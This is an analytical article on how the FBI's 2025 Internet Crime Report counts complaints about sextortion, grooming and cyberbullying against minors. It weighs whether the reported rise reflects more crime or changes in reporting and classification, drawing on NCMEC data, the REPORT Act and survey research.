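# The rise in cybercrime against minors in the FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report

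## How the FBI counts internet crimes against minors

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the bureau's yearly account of the internet crimes people report to it. In the chapter on complainants aged 17 or younger, the FBI wrote that recent trends point to "a serious rise in cybercrimes targeting minors". It named the drivers as sextortion (threats to publish someone's sexual images), cyberbullying, and online grooming (winning a child's trust online to exploit them sexually). Click2Houston's *Texas among top US states in victims of cyber scams* (April 6, 2026) reported 1,008,597 complaints overall, up from 859,532 in 2024.

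The FBI reports a "serious rise" in cybercrime against minors but doesn't say how large it is or when it began. It gives only one total, 13,168 complaints in 2025. Complaints are not the same as crimes, since one crime can produce two complaints or none, and the person who files may be a parent. None of the three drivers of the rise is a category in the FBI's tables. The size of the rise therefore depends a good deal on how the FBI counts.

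### The Internet Crime Complaint Center

The FBI receives the complaints through the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose analysts read them. The center opened in May 2000 to deal with fraud and was originally called the Internet Fraud Complaint Center, according to IC3's *About Us* page. The FBI changed the name in October 2003 because so many cases overlapped with other kinds of internet crime.

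The complaint form still looks like a form for fraud. One of its seven steps is for financial transactions, but none is for images, threats or abuse, which the filer has to describe in a text box of at most 3,500 characters. In *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide from its elder fraud hotline, the US Department of Justice tells filers to use a laptop or desktop computer rather than a phone, to finish in one sitting, and to put transactions and the scammer's contact details before the story. This advice suits a retiree who has wired money to a stranger better than a teenager who owns only a phone and has lost no money.

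Anyone in the United States or abroad who believes an internet crime has affected them may file a complaint, and people may also file for someone else. According to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions*, analysts review and research complaints and pass them to police forces and partner agencies where they think fit. They also combine related complaints into larger referrals. IC3 does not investigate complaints or decide which ones other agencies take up. It does not accept attachments, so filers keep their own evidence. Filers cannot withdraw or amend a complaint, so they have to file a new one to add information.

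### What the tables count

Four terms carry most of the weight in the FBI's tables, and the report's appendices explain them, some more fully than others.

Appendix C defines a complainant as the individual who files the complaint. The complainant is not necessarily the victim, but IC3 does not consistently distinguish the two, as the example below shows.

IC3 gives each complaint at most one category, called a crime type, such as Extortion, Investment or Identity Theft. The 2025 tables list 26 crime types, but many complaints seem to have none. The published rows add up to 768,452 complaints, about 240,000 short of the year's total, and according to Appendix C, analysts review complaints only "as appropriate". An IC3 table for a single state has another row, "No Lead Value", which is missing from the national table. The remaining complaints may belong in that row, though the FBI does not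 explain the gap.

A descriptor is a tag that IC3 can add to a complaint once it has a crime type. The three descriptors in 2025 were Cryptocurrency, AI Related and Crimes Against Children, and a complaint can carry several. Crimes Against Children covers the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Appendix B describes descriptors as marking the medium or tool of a crime, for tracking purposes only. Crimes Against Children fits that description poorly because it is based on the victim's age, probably because it was still a crime type in the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. AI Related has a much looser test, which requires only that the complaint refer to artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone has confirmed that the offender used it.

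Adjusted loss is the amount of money that IC3 records as lost after its analysts review a complaint, convert foreign currencies where they can, and try to remove double counting. The FBI gives no fuller definition. The measure can miss the harm in crimes against children, because a victim who sends more images under threat but pays nothing has an adjusted loss of zero.

The figures are less precise than they look. Complainants do not have to give an age range, and the FBI leaves those who give none out of its age tables. The six age groups for 2025 add up to 789,768 complaints, so more than one complaint in five has no age. Some people also file twice. The FBI says it removes duplicates from its loss figures as far as possible, but it does not say the same of its complaint counts. Crime types and losses can change as an investigation proceeds, and the FBI calls its statistics an assessment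 at one point in time. The age groups also differ within the report, since the general tables have a group for people under 20, which includes 18- and 19-year-olds, while the chapter on minors stops at 17.

### One complaint, several possible places

In a hypothetical case that illustrates these rules, a 15-year-old sends a private picture to someone they met in an online game. That person threatens to show it to the teenager's classmates unless the teenager pays, and the teenager hands over $50 on a gift card.

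If the teenager files a complaint, the IC3 form, as it stood in June 2026, first asks whether the filer was the one affected, and then whether the complainant is 17 or younger. The teenager answers yes to both. An analyst would most likely classify the complaint as Extortion, because Appendix B defines that as extracting money or property through intimidation and includes threats of public exposure. The analyst would also add the Crimes Against Children tag. The complaint then adds one to the Extortion row for minors, one to the Crimes Against Children row, and $50 to the losses.

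Small changes in the story affect how the complaint is classified. If the teenager writes that the picture is an AI-generated fake, the complaint also qualifies for the AI Related tag. If the offender wanted bitcoin, it also qualifies for Cryptocurrency. A complaint with both tags would appear in one crime-type row and three descriptor rows, so those rows cannot be added together. If the offender demanded more pictures but no money, the crime type is harder to choose, because the definition of Extortion covers only money and property. The analyst might use Other, the row for matters that fit no IC3 crime type, and this seems to happen often. In the IC3 table for one state, analysts put 68 of the 122 complaints tagged Crimes Against Children under Extortion and 54 under Other.

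If the teenager's mother, aged 44, files the complaint instead, Appendix C treats her as the complainant because she is the individual filing. The FBI then counts the complaint in the 40 to 49 age group, not among the 13,168 complaints from minors. The complaint can keep its Crimes Against Children tag, because Appendix B allows the tag when someone from another age group reports a crime against a child.

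On the complaint form, however, a mother who answers that she was not the one affected gives her own contact details separately and enters her child as the complainant. IC3 also tells filers that the complainant is the person affected by the crime. If she follows these instructions, the complaint may well be counted in the child's age group. So the complaint could be counted under either her age or her child's, depending on how she fills in the form and which definition IC3 uses for its tables. If she gives no age, the complaint isn't counted in any age group.

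Some complaints about crimes against children appear to fall outside the minors' group. IC3 put the Crimes Against Children tag on 7,239 complaints in 2025, and 5,200 of those came from complainants aged 17 or younger. The other 2,039, or 28 percent, came from older people or from people without a recorded age. The state table roughly indicates the mix, with 75 of its 122 tagged complaints from people under 20 and 19 from people aged 20 or over, leaving 28 without an age. Some of the older complainants may be parents, and others may be adults reporting what happened to them as children, but the tables do not separate the two.

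The family could also file twice, once from the teenager's account and once from the mother's, which would add two complaints to the total for one crime.

### Three terms without a row

The FBI attributes the rise to sextortion, online grooming and cyberbullying, but none of these appears among the 26 crime types and three descriptors. The closest entry in the tables for each is a poor match.

Sextortion means threatening to publish someone's sexual images, or to use violence, to get money, obedience or more images. The FBI describes two ways it begins. Usually the victim believes they are talking to someone their own age who wants a relationship, or to someone offering something of value. In other cases the first message is a threat from a person who claims to have a revealing picture. The picture need not be genuine. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a leaflet from a US training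 centre for police and others who work on such cases, includes real, stolen and AI-generated images in its definition.

The crime type closest to sextortion is Extortion, which also includes threats of physical harm or criminal prosecution unrelated to sexual images. The FBI publishes a separate count of sextortion submissions elsewhere in the report, but the appendices do not define the term or explain how submissions were selected, so outsiders cannot reproduce that count from the crime types.

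Online grooming is even harder to find in the FBI's figures. It can go on for weeks before anyone makes a threat or asks for money, and a complaint at that stage matches none of the fraud categories. The Crimes Against Children tag would fit, presumably alongside Other or Harassment/Stalking. But that tag also covers sextortion of minors and other sexual abuse, and the FBI does not break it down, so a rise in tagged complaints could come from grooming, sextortion or both.

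Cyberbullying is repeated harassment or humiliation through digital media, usually among young people. The closest crime type in the FBI's report is Harassment/Stalking, which Appendix B defines as repeated words or conduct that serve no legitimate purpose and aim to annoy, alarm or distress a particular person. Most cyberbullying would meet that definition, though a single cruel post might not count as repeated. The definition doesn't specify who the offender is, so it would also cover a stranger or former partner who follows a 17-year-old from one account to the next. If a bully threatens injury, the analyst could instead choose Threats of Violence, a separate crime type for threats outside extortion. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so the case would then not be counted under Harassment/Stalking.

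### The other place to report

The FBI also wants most of these cases to go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) rather than IC3. NCMEC is a private US nonprofit that helps find missing children and works against child sexual exploitation. IC3's home page, *Welcome to the Internet Crime Complaint Center*, tells people to report crimes against children there. Another IC3 page directs reports about children to NCMEC, reports of violent crime and terrorism to an FBI tip line, and reports of frauds, scams and intrusions to IC3.

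NCMEC takes the reports through its CyberTipline, which it set up in 1998. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for the year, about twenty times the number of complaints IC3 received about all types of internet crime. But the two totals measure different things. About 99 percent of CyberTipline reports come from technology companies, because federal law requires US companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it on their services. The public sent 170,193 reports, and a little over 5,700 came directly from victims. 77 percent of all reports concerned users outside the United States, and only 9 percent had a known US origin.

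NCMEC's staff sort the reports before police see them. They label a report a referral if it has enough detail to act on, usually about the user, the images and a possible location, and informational if it has too little detail or contains an image that has already gone viral. US cases go to the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces and to other local, state and federal agencies, and the FBI has access to the same case system. NCMEC's categories are closer to the FBI's sentence than IC3's are. Its online enticement category covers communicating online with someone believed to be a child with intent to commit a sexual offense or abduction, which includes both grooming and sextortion. The CyberTipline does not cover cyberbullying without a sexual element.

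IC3 encourages people to file even when they are unsure whether their complaint qualifies, and in 2025 it referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC. (This figure's similarity to NCMEC's count of reports from victims appears to be a coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things.) A case may therefore appear in both systems, and adding their totals would count it twice.

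In the invented case, a mother who read the home page before opening the form would go straight to NCMEC, and IC3 would receive no complaint. Plenty of families presumably do that, and others tell no one. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, noted that the FBI's report relies entirely on what people submit and that an unknown number of victims never report. The FBI writes that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims of sextortion from asking for help. The 13,168 complaints are therefore a partial count of crimes against minors, and the FBI doesn't estimate how many are missing. The count can still be used to measure a rise, but only if the share of families who report to IC3 stays roughly the same from year to year.

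## What the report says about complainants aged 17 or younger

The chapter on minors takes up five of the report's 66 pages, and four of those are tables. People aged 17 or younger filed 13,168 complaints in 2025, or 1.3 percent of the 1,008,597 that IC3 received. Their adjusted losses came to $12,988,892, which is an average of $986 per complaint and less than 0.1 percent of the $20.9 billion that complainants of all ages lost.

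In three short paragraphs on the first page, the FBI describes the "serious rise" and what is driving it, says it is investigating 764, a violent online network that coerces children into harming themselves, and reports more than 5,700 referrals to NCMEC. It doesn't say how large the rise was. Its chapter on people aged 60 or over is much fuller, reporting that complaints rose 37 percent and losses 59 percent in a year, charting both back to 2018, and showing three years of crime types side by side. The FBI doesn't explain why it gives no such comparison for the younger group.

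### What minors complained about

Five crime types account for about three quarters of the complaints from minors. The averages in the last column come from dividing one FBI figure by another.

| Crime type | Complaints | Share of 13,168 | Adjusted loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 5,151 | 39% | $468,831 | $91 |
| Personal Data Breach | 1,510 | 11% | $500,264 | $331 |
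| Other | 1,460 | 11% | $1,810,134 | $1,240 |
| Harassment/Stalking | 1,053 | 8% | $203,807 | $194 |
| Phishing/Spoofing | 878 | 7% | $77,852 | $89 |

The 26 crime types add up to 12,631 complaints, leaving 537 without a listed type. That is 4 percent of the minors' complaints, compared with 24 percent for all ages, so the minors' table is more complete than the table for all ages. The listed losses are only $500 short of the total.

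Extortion makes up a far larger share of minors' complaints than of all complaints, where it accounts for 9 percent. Minors filed 1.3 percent of all complaints but 5.8 percent of those about extortion, 5.2 percent about threats of violence and 4.9 percent about harassment or stalking. The FBI's emphasis on threats and bullying therefore fits what minors reported in 2025, whatever happened in earlier years.

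Complaints about sextortion, grooming and cyberbullying would mostly fall under Extortion, Harassment/Stalking, Threats of Violence or Other. Those four categories hold 7,915 complaints, or 60 percent of the total, though some of these will concern something else. Another 4,716 complaints, more than a third, fall under fraud, account theft and similar types. They include 825 about sales in which the goods or the payment never arrived, 246 about fake jobs, and 164 about overpayment, a scam in which someone sends the victim too much money and asks them to send part of it elsewhere. This division is imprecise because an analyst might file a stolen private picture under Personal Data Breach, which covers the theft of confidential data.

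Minors filed 5,200 complaints with the Crimes Against Children tag and 5,151 under Extortion, but the two groups only partly overlap. IC3's table for one state shows a near-even split between Extortion and Other, but minors' complaints nationally can't follow that pattern because only 1,460 of them are under Other. Even if every complaint under Other, Harassment/Stalking and Threats of Violence carried the tag, 2,436 tagged complaints would remain, and most of them presumably belong to Extortion. This suggests that roughly half of the minors' extortion complaints involved sexual exploitation, and the true share could be much higher.

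### Why the losses say little about the harm

Extortion is the largest category by number of complaints but only the eighth largest by losses, with 3.6 percent of the minors' total and an average of $91 per complaint. Complaints tagged Crimes Against Children average even less, at $57. Teenagers usually have little money to hand over, so the abuse can be very serious even when the loss is small.

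Three types of crime account for 60 percent of minors' losses but only 345 of their complaints, or 2.6 percent. Minors filed 237 complaints about investment fraud and lost $4.7 million, about $20,000 each. Another 99 complaints concerned people posing as government officials, with losses of $1.4 million. Nine complaints about data breaches involved losses of $1.7 million, or roughly $188,000 each.

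The nine data breach complaints look odd for this age group, because the FBI's definition of Data Breach excludes break-ins to personal computers and accounts and so mostly covers organizations. Perhaps a teenager filed for a family business, or an adult chose the wrong age range. The FBI doesn't explain these complaints. If even a few of them came from adults, minors lost well under $13 million.

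Georgia's figures show how much a few cases can change the national total. Complainants there filed 317 of the minors' complaints and reported losses of $3,087,376, nearly a quarter of the national figure. Minors in North Carolina filed 365 complaints but reported losses of only $27,457. Without Georgia, the national average loss would drop from $986 to about $770. The FBI doesn't publish the median or individual losses, so Georgia's total could reflect one very large loss or several. If Georgia's losses are more typical in 2026, the national total could fall by a fifth even if criminals target children just as often.

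California had the most complaints from people aged 17 or younger, with 1,492, followed by Texas with 1,082 and Florida with 702. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania came next. The same six states lead the count for all ages, in the same order.

Prepaid and gift cards made up 31 percent of the payments that minors reported to the FBI, peer-to-peer services 20 percent, debit or credit cards 15 percent, cryptocurrency (including payments at crypto ATMs) 10 percent, and wire transfers 6 percent. Checks, cash, money orders and other methods made up the rest. Gift cards probably rank first because a teenager can buy one in a shop without a bank account.

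The amounts lost follow a different pattern from these percentages, which describe how often minors used each method. The 950 complaints from minors with the Cryptocurrency tag account for $5.6 million, or 43 percent of all minors' losses. Some of that money may not have moved as cryptocurrency, since a complaint only has to mention virtual currency to get the tag.

### Sextortion figures that include adults

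In a chapter on fraud, the FBI says that IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion. This figure covers all ages, and the largest group is people in their twenties. A reader could easily mistake it for a count of children because the passage opens by describing threats involving pictures of a child.

| Age | Sextortion submissions | Adjusted loss | Loss per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
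| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1,297,653 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7,282,686 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8,063,178 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6,507,936 | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6,186,794 | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14,894,547 | $2,433 |

The six groups add up to 64,283, so more than 10,000 submissions have no age. Some of those may involve children too.

The 11,316 sextortion submissions from the youngest group include some from 18- and 19-year-olds. Across all crime types, people of those ages filed 18,086 of the 31,254 complaints from people under 20, or more than half. For extortion, minors filed 5,151 of the group's 13,110 complaints, or 39 percent. If the same share applied to sextortion, about 4,400 of the submissions would have come from minors. This rough estimate may be too low if many offenders wanted pictures and not money.

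The report's overall figures for Crimes Against Children have a similar problem, because about 2,000 of the 7,239 tagged complaints fall outside the minors' group. The losses are even less representative of children. People aged 60 or over filed just 94 of the tagged complaints but account for $5.8 million of the $6.7 million in losses. The 5,200 tagged complaints from minors account for $298,240, so the overall total is more than 20 times that amount.

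The 5,700 submissions referred to NCMEC may not all be about sextortion, and some could be complaints about grooming or other abuse. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* presents them as part of the 75,000 sextortion submissions. The FBI prints the two figures next to each other in its passage on sextortion, but it describes the 5,700 only as submissions "involving minors" and repeats the number in the chapter on minors without tying it to sextortion.

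If each referral corresponds to one complaint, at least 500 of the 5,700 referrals came from outside the 5,200 tagged complaints from minors, for example from parents who filed under their own age. There were also fewer referrals than the 7,239 tagged complaints from all ages, so IC3 did not refer at least 1,400 of those. The FBI says that it refers complaints "when appropriate" but gives no criteria.

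### Complainants aged 60 and over

People aged 60 or over filed 201,266 complaints, 15 times as many as minors, and lost $7.7 billion, about 600 times as much. Their average loss was $38,500, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each, nearly as many as all the complaints from minors.

Complaints from people aged 60 or over are mostly about deception. The most common types are phishing (48,064 complaints), fake technical support (21,333) and investment fraud (16,926). Extortion makes up less than 5 percent. Still, the two groups are much closer in the number of extortion complaints than in any other category of that size, with 9,111 from the older group and 5,151 from minors. The older complainants lost almost $6,000 per extortion complaint. A ranking by losses puts them first by a wide margin, and the minors' extortion complaints barely show up in it.

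### How the press reported the finding

Most of the early coverage ranked the findings by money. The FBI's own announcement, which HSToday reprinted as *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, covers cryptocurrency, artificial intelligence and losses among older people, and does not mention minors at all. (It also says that losses among people over 60 rose 37 percent, which is the increase in their complaints. Their losses rose 59 percent.)

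News outlets made similar choices. *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), from the local television station KTVU, led with the $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) opened with the cost of fraud. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, led with the losses of people aged 60 or over. CyberScoop included the referrals to NCMEC, but well after the figures for investment fraud and business email scams.

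Some articles that covered the finding on minors added errors or claims of their own. Blizine's *The FBI just dropped its 2025 internet crime report*, a repost of a Fast Company article, quotes the sentence about a serious rise but puts the minors' losses at almost $13 billion, a thousand times too high. The same sentence gives the correct average loss of $986 and a count of just over 13,000 complaints, which multiply to about $13 million. The article also says that cybercriminals have traditionally not focused on younger people and are now beginning to, a historical claim the FBI does not make.

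The Daily Observer's *FBI finds surge in sextortion, aggressive grooming targeting minors* (2026), published in Bangladesh at the end of May, covers only the chapter on minors. It copies the main totals correctly and points out how far Georgia's losses exceed its share of complaints. But its wording goes beyond the source. It describes the referrals to NCMEC as vetted "high-priority cases". It also calls Crimes Against Children a "strict legal descriptor", whereas the FBI says it uses descriptors only for tracking. Finally, it blames "transnational predators", although the FBI's chapter on minors has no information on where the offenders are.

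The FBI's local offices have continued to publicize the finding. In June 2026, as schools closed for the summer, the bureau's Jacksonville office warned families about online predators. News4Jax's *FBI Jacksonville urges families to protect children from online predators* (2026) reported the warning. The "serious rise" became a "sharp rise" in this coverage, still without a percentage. The article gives the 75,000 sextortion submissions and the 5,700 referrals in a single sentence, without noting that the first figure includes adults. It also reports more than 600 sextortion complaints in Florida from people under 20. That number cannot be compared with the 702 complaints of every kind from Florida's minors, because it includes 18- and 19-year-olds.

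## Whether the crimes rose or the reporting of them

The FBI and child-protection groups read the growing number of complaints as a sign that criminals are harming more children. The count could also grow because more victims report crimes, or because the FBI sorts the reports differently. All three explanations could be true at once, and solid evidence supports each.

The FBI's figures for people aged 17 or younger can't show whether the crimes or the reporting of them rose, because its report on 2024 has no comparable figures. The closest group with figures for both years is complainants under 20, but 18- and 19-year-olds filed more than half of that group's complaints in 2025.

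### The evidence for more victims

Complaints from people under 20 rose 74 percent, from 17,993 in 2024 to 31,254 in 2025. Complaints from every other age group also rose, but more slowly, including increases of 57 percent among people in their twenties and 37 percent among those aged 60 or over. Total complaints rose 17 percent. Among people under 20, some of the largest increases were in the categories where sextortion, grooming and bullying would appear.

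| Complaints from people under 20 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 6,540 | 13,110 | +100% |
| Harassment/Stalking | 548 | 1,827 | +233% |
| Threats of Violence | 118 | 508 | +331% |
| Other | 318 | 2,159 | +579% |
| Crimes Against Children | 1,367 | no longer a crime type | |
| All complaints | 17,993 | 31,254 | +74% |

Across all ages, sextortion submissions rose about 37 percent, from 54,936 to more than 75,000, and Harassment/Stalking complaints rose 85 percent, from 11,672 to 21,557.

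Part of the growth came before 2025. The FBI counted 2,361 complaints under Crimes Against Children in 2023 and 4,472 in 2024, an increase of 89 percent, and the category was a crime type in both years. Extortion complaints across all ages rose 79 percent over the same period. The changes the FBI made in 2025 cannot explain those increases. If "recent trends" in the FBI's sentence means the period since 2023, its claim has better support than the 2025 figures alone provide.

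According to NCMEC, the reports it received directly from victims more than doubled in 2025. No law requires victims to report, so either more children were harmed or more of those harmed came forward.

Surveys avoid this ambiguity because researchers ask everyone in a sample, including those who never told anyone. The longest series on sextortion comes from the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* reports that 5 percent of about 5,000 American middle and high school students had experienced sextortion in 2016, and 5.3 percent in 2019. In May 2025 the figure was 15.4 percent of 3,500 teenagers aged 13 to 17.

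Chance and the slightly different age ranges are unlikely to explain a tripling. Teenagers also exchange more sexual pictures than before, which gives offenders more to threaten them with. In the 2025 survey, 23.9 percent had sent a sexual message or picture and 32.4 percent had received one. Florida Atlantic University's *Study Finds Teen 'Sexting' Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks* describes this as a marked increase on 2019. Together, these increases are good evidence that sextortion of teenagers became more common between 2019 and 2025. But the researchers have no survey data from the years between, so the increase could have ended before 2024.

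### More complaints now have an age

Far fewer complaints lacked an age in 2025 than in 2024. The six age groups in the FBI's tables covered 63 percent of all complaints in 2024 and 78 percent in 2025, so the count of young complainants could have grown even if no more young people filed.

Complaints that included an age rose 46 percent from 2024 to 2025. If people under 20 had kept their 2024 share of those complaints, they would have filed about 26,200 in 2025, roughly 5,100 fewer than they did. Roughly three fifths of the increase in their complaints therefore matches the growth across all ages. Some of that growth presumably reflects a real rise in crime, but none of it is particular to the young.

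The effect is easiest to see in extortion. Complaints nearly doubled among people in their twenties and more than doubled among those in their thirties, forties and fifties, much as they did among people under 20. They fell only among people aged 60 or over. Yet the total for all ages rose just 3 percent, from 86,415 to 89,129. The FBI must therefore have assigned an age to many complaints that would have had none the year before. Its tables give an age group for 54 percent of extortion complaints in 2024 and 94 percent in 2025.

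The figures can be roughly corrected by assuming that complainants without a recorded age had the same mix of ages as the others. People under 20 filed 14 percent of the extortion complaints with a recorded age in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. Applying those shares to all extortion complaints gives about 12,000 complaints from people under 20 in 2024 and 13,900 in 2025, a rise of about 16 percent rather than a doubling.

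This correction may be too strong. Complaints without an age fell by about 98,000 between the two years, and complaints from the United Kingdom fell by nearly the same number, from 102,692 to 4,106. The FBI doesn't explain either change, but a large batch of British complaints without ages in 2024 would account for both. If that batch included many extortion complaints from adults, the real increase among young people was larger than 16 percent. The fall in British complaints also pulled down the overall growth rate, which was 17 percent, compared with 32 percent for complaints that gave a US state or territory.

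The reported losses are another reason to doubt that extortion of young people doubled. Complaints from people under 20 doubled, but their losses fell from $2.1 million to $1.7 million, so the average loss per complaint dropped from $318 to $131. More young people may have reported threats they had refused to pay. But offenders may also have settled for less money or demanded pictures instead, so the lower average doesn't prove that the growth came from reporting.

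After the same age correction, Harassment/Stalking complaints from people under 20 still more than doubled, from about 850 to about 2,000. But complaints from people in their twenties and thirties also nearly tripled, before any correction, so whatever drove the increase was not confined to teenagers.

### A crime type that became a tag

In 2024, Crimes Against Children was a crime type, so an analyst who chose it could not also choose Extortion. In 2025, it was a descriptor that could accompany any crime type. The count went from 4,472 to 7,239, an apparent rise of 62 percent.

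The change could produce such a rise without any additional crimes. Suppose IC3 receives the same 100 complaints about the sexual exploitation of children in both years, and 60 of them involve a demand for money. In 2024 an analyst files those 60 under Extortion and the other 40 under Crimes Against Children. In 2025 the analyst tags all 100 as Crimes Against Children but must still give each one a crime type. The 60 stay under Extortion, and the other 40 move to types such as Other or Harassment/Stalking. The Crimes Against Children count rises from 40 to 100, and the remaining crime types gain 40 complaints.

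The FBI's three-year table for all ages does not make this comparison. It lists 2,361 complaints for 2023, 4,472 for 2024 and an asterisk for 2025, although the 2025 figure, 7,239, appears elsewhere in the report. According to the table's note, the FBI did not capture the crime type or descriptor in years marked with an asterisk. That isn't quite right for 2025, when the FBI captured it in a different form, but omitting the figure is still sensible. The table for people aged 60 or over lists 26, 25 and 94 for the three years as if they were comparable.

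Adding up the affected categories removes most of the distortion, because a complaint that moves from one to another stays in the sum. In 2024, complaints for people under 20 in Extortion, Harassment/Stalking, Threats of Violence, Other and Crimes Against Children totaled 8,891. In 2025, when Crimes Against Children no longer had its own row, the other four totaled 17,604. The total still nearly doubled, so the new tag explains little of the growth. Missing ages explain much more of it, since the increase in these categories falls to about 17 percent under the same assumption as before.

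The FBI also left 2,446 complaints from people under 20 without a listed crime type in 2024 but only 1,219 in 2025, which would have raised the 2025 counts for some crime types. The sextortion count rose by about 37 percent while extortion as a whole barely grew. Sextortion may have replaced other kinds of extortion, or IC3 may have searched for it more thoroughly, but the count alone can't show which.

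### What a new law did to company reports

A change in the law affected NCMEC's figures in the same period, which makes them a weaker check on the FBI's. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, or REPORT Act, became law on May 7, 2024. Companies already had to report child sexual abuse material, and the act also required them to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which had been voluntary. It lengthened the time companies must keep the contents of a report from 90 days to a year and raised the maximum fines, according to a summary by Tech Policy Press. Higher fines probably give companies a reason to report doubtful cases as well as clear ones.

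Trafficking reports show how large the effect can be. Online platforms sent 8,480 of them in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the act. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase directly to the act and says the new figures give a more realistic picture of how many children traffickers sell online. This explanation is persuasive because the number of trafficked children is very unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years, whereas a new legal duty could easily change what companies report.

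The law's effect on enticement reports is harder to isolate. NCMEC says it affected them too, and the child-protection group Thorn says in *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report Says About Child Safety* that it likely contributed to the 2024 spike. But enticement reports had already more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2023, before Congress acted. The law can't explain that earlier growth, though companies may have become better at finding such cases on their own.

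The REPORT Act does not explain the rise in IC3 complaints, because it applies to technology companies and IC3's complaints come from the public. But it makes NCMEC's recent totals much weaker as independent confirmation of the FBI's claim, since the law would sharply increase company reports even if offenders' behavior had not changed.

### Why the counts can also fall

Encryption has reduced the number of reports NCMEC receives. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC (2025) also attributed part of the drop to "bundling", a new feature that lets a platform combine many reports about one viral image or video. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using it in March 2024, and a year later no other company had adopted it.

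Bundling doesn't account for all of the decline. *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), a statement to a House subcommittee by NCMEC's chief legal officer, gives a figure of 29.2 million for 2024 when the incidents inside the bundles are counted separately, still 7 million fewer than in 2023. A change in the images Meta reported explained at most 200,000 of that drop. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss had each sent at least 20 percent fewer reports, and NCMEC didn't know why.

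Souras considered end-to-end encryption on Facebook Messenger the most likely cause. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the company can't scan it for abuse. Meta began making this encryption the default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Even after adjustment for other changes at Meta, Facebook's reports fell by about 6.9 million, nearly as much as the whole decline. The timing and size of the drop fit this explanation, although NCMEC has long warned about encryption and so had reason to look for this effect.

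According to Souras, the fall in reports did not mean that crimes fell. That is a fair reading, but by the same reasoning, a rise in reports does not prove that crimes rose. In 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, similarly warned against treating 36 million reports as 36 million victims.

IC3's count is too low, partly because some victims are too ashamed to report. The Cyberbullying Research Center also cites fear of parents' reactions and of prosecution, because prosecutors can apply child pornography laws to a minor who shares a picture of themselves. Some parents also file under their own age, which lowers the count further. If IC3 only recently began telling parents to enter the child as the complainant, some complaints would have moved from the parents' age groups to the children's, but the FBI does not say in its reports when those instructions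 began.

These gaps distort the trend only if the share of victims who report changes. That share probably rises when officials urge people to come forward, and in 2025 IC3 published four warnings about violent online networks and other groups that threaten young people.

A small change in victims' willingness to report would change the count a great deal. The United States has more than 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so the survey figure of 15.4 percent implies about three million victims of sextortion. If only a tenth of them were victimized in 2025, that would be 300,000 teenagers. IC3 received 11,316 sextortion submissions from people under 20, which would be fewer than 4 for every 100 of those victims. If the share who report rose from 2 percent to 4 percent, complaints would double even if the number of victims stayed the same.

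### What a survey would have to show

Pacific Standard's *How Unreliable Data Leads to the Undercounting of Cybercrime*, an older magazine article, supported more detailed categories but argued that they would not fix the main problem, victims' reluctance to go to the authorities. Similarly, the FBI's new tag for crimes against children can help analysts find such cases among the complaints, but not cases that were never reported.

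Congress tried to improve the data with the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America*, the act required the FBI to add cybercrime to its national system for crimes recorded by police. It also required the Bureau of Justice Statistics to add cybercrime to the National Crime Victimization Survey. That survey is based on interviews with people aged 12 and over in a sample of households about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported, so it could include most teenagers but not younger children.

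The act also led to an expert panel, whose report for the National Academies, *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), proposed taking the basic levels of cybercrime from police records and from incident reports by operators of critical infrastructure. The panel would use the victimization survey to show the effects on people, and IC3's complaints to help explain the technology behind the figures. It listed underreporting among the main obstacles to measuring cybercrime. The National Academies' press release, *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data* (2025), adds that at least 13 federal agencies collect such data without shared definitions. The panel was writing about cybercrime in general, but its plan gives IC3 a supporting role, and the FBI's statement about minors relies on the complaints for more than that.

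Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, researchers at the University of New Hampshire, measured online abuse of children without relying on complaints. For *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (2022), they surveyed 2,639 people aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods. Of these, 15.6 percent reported some form of online sexual abuse before turning 18, including 5.4 percent whom an adult had groomed online and 3.5 percent who had experienced sextortion. The survey gives a baseline for how common these crimes were. But they ran it only once, in late 2021, when the oldest respondents had been adults for about ten years, so it can't show what happened to children in 2024 or 2025.

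Measuring a trend requires repeated rounds of the same survey, because results from different surveys can vary widely. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), based on 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, found that 20 percent of the teenagers had experienced sextortion. The Cyberbullying Research Center's figure from a survey that same year was 15.4 percent. That gap is larger than many plausible year-to-year changes. Comparing Thorn's 20 percent with the 3.5 percent from New Hampshire would suggest a nearly sixfold increase, but much of it could come from differences in wording, ages and methods.

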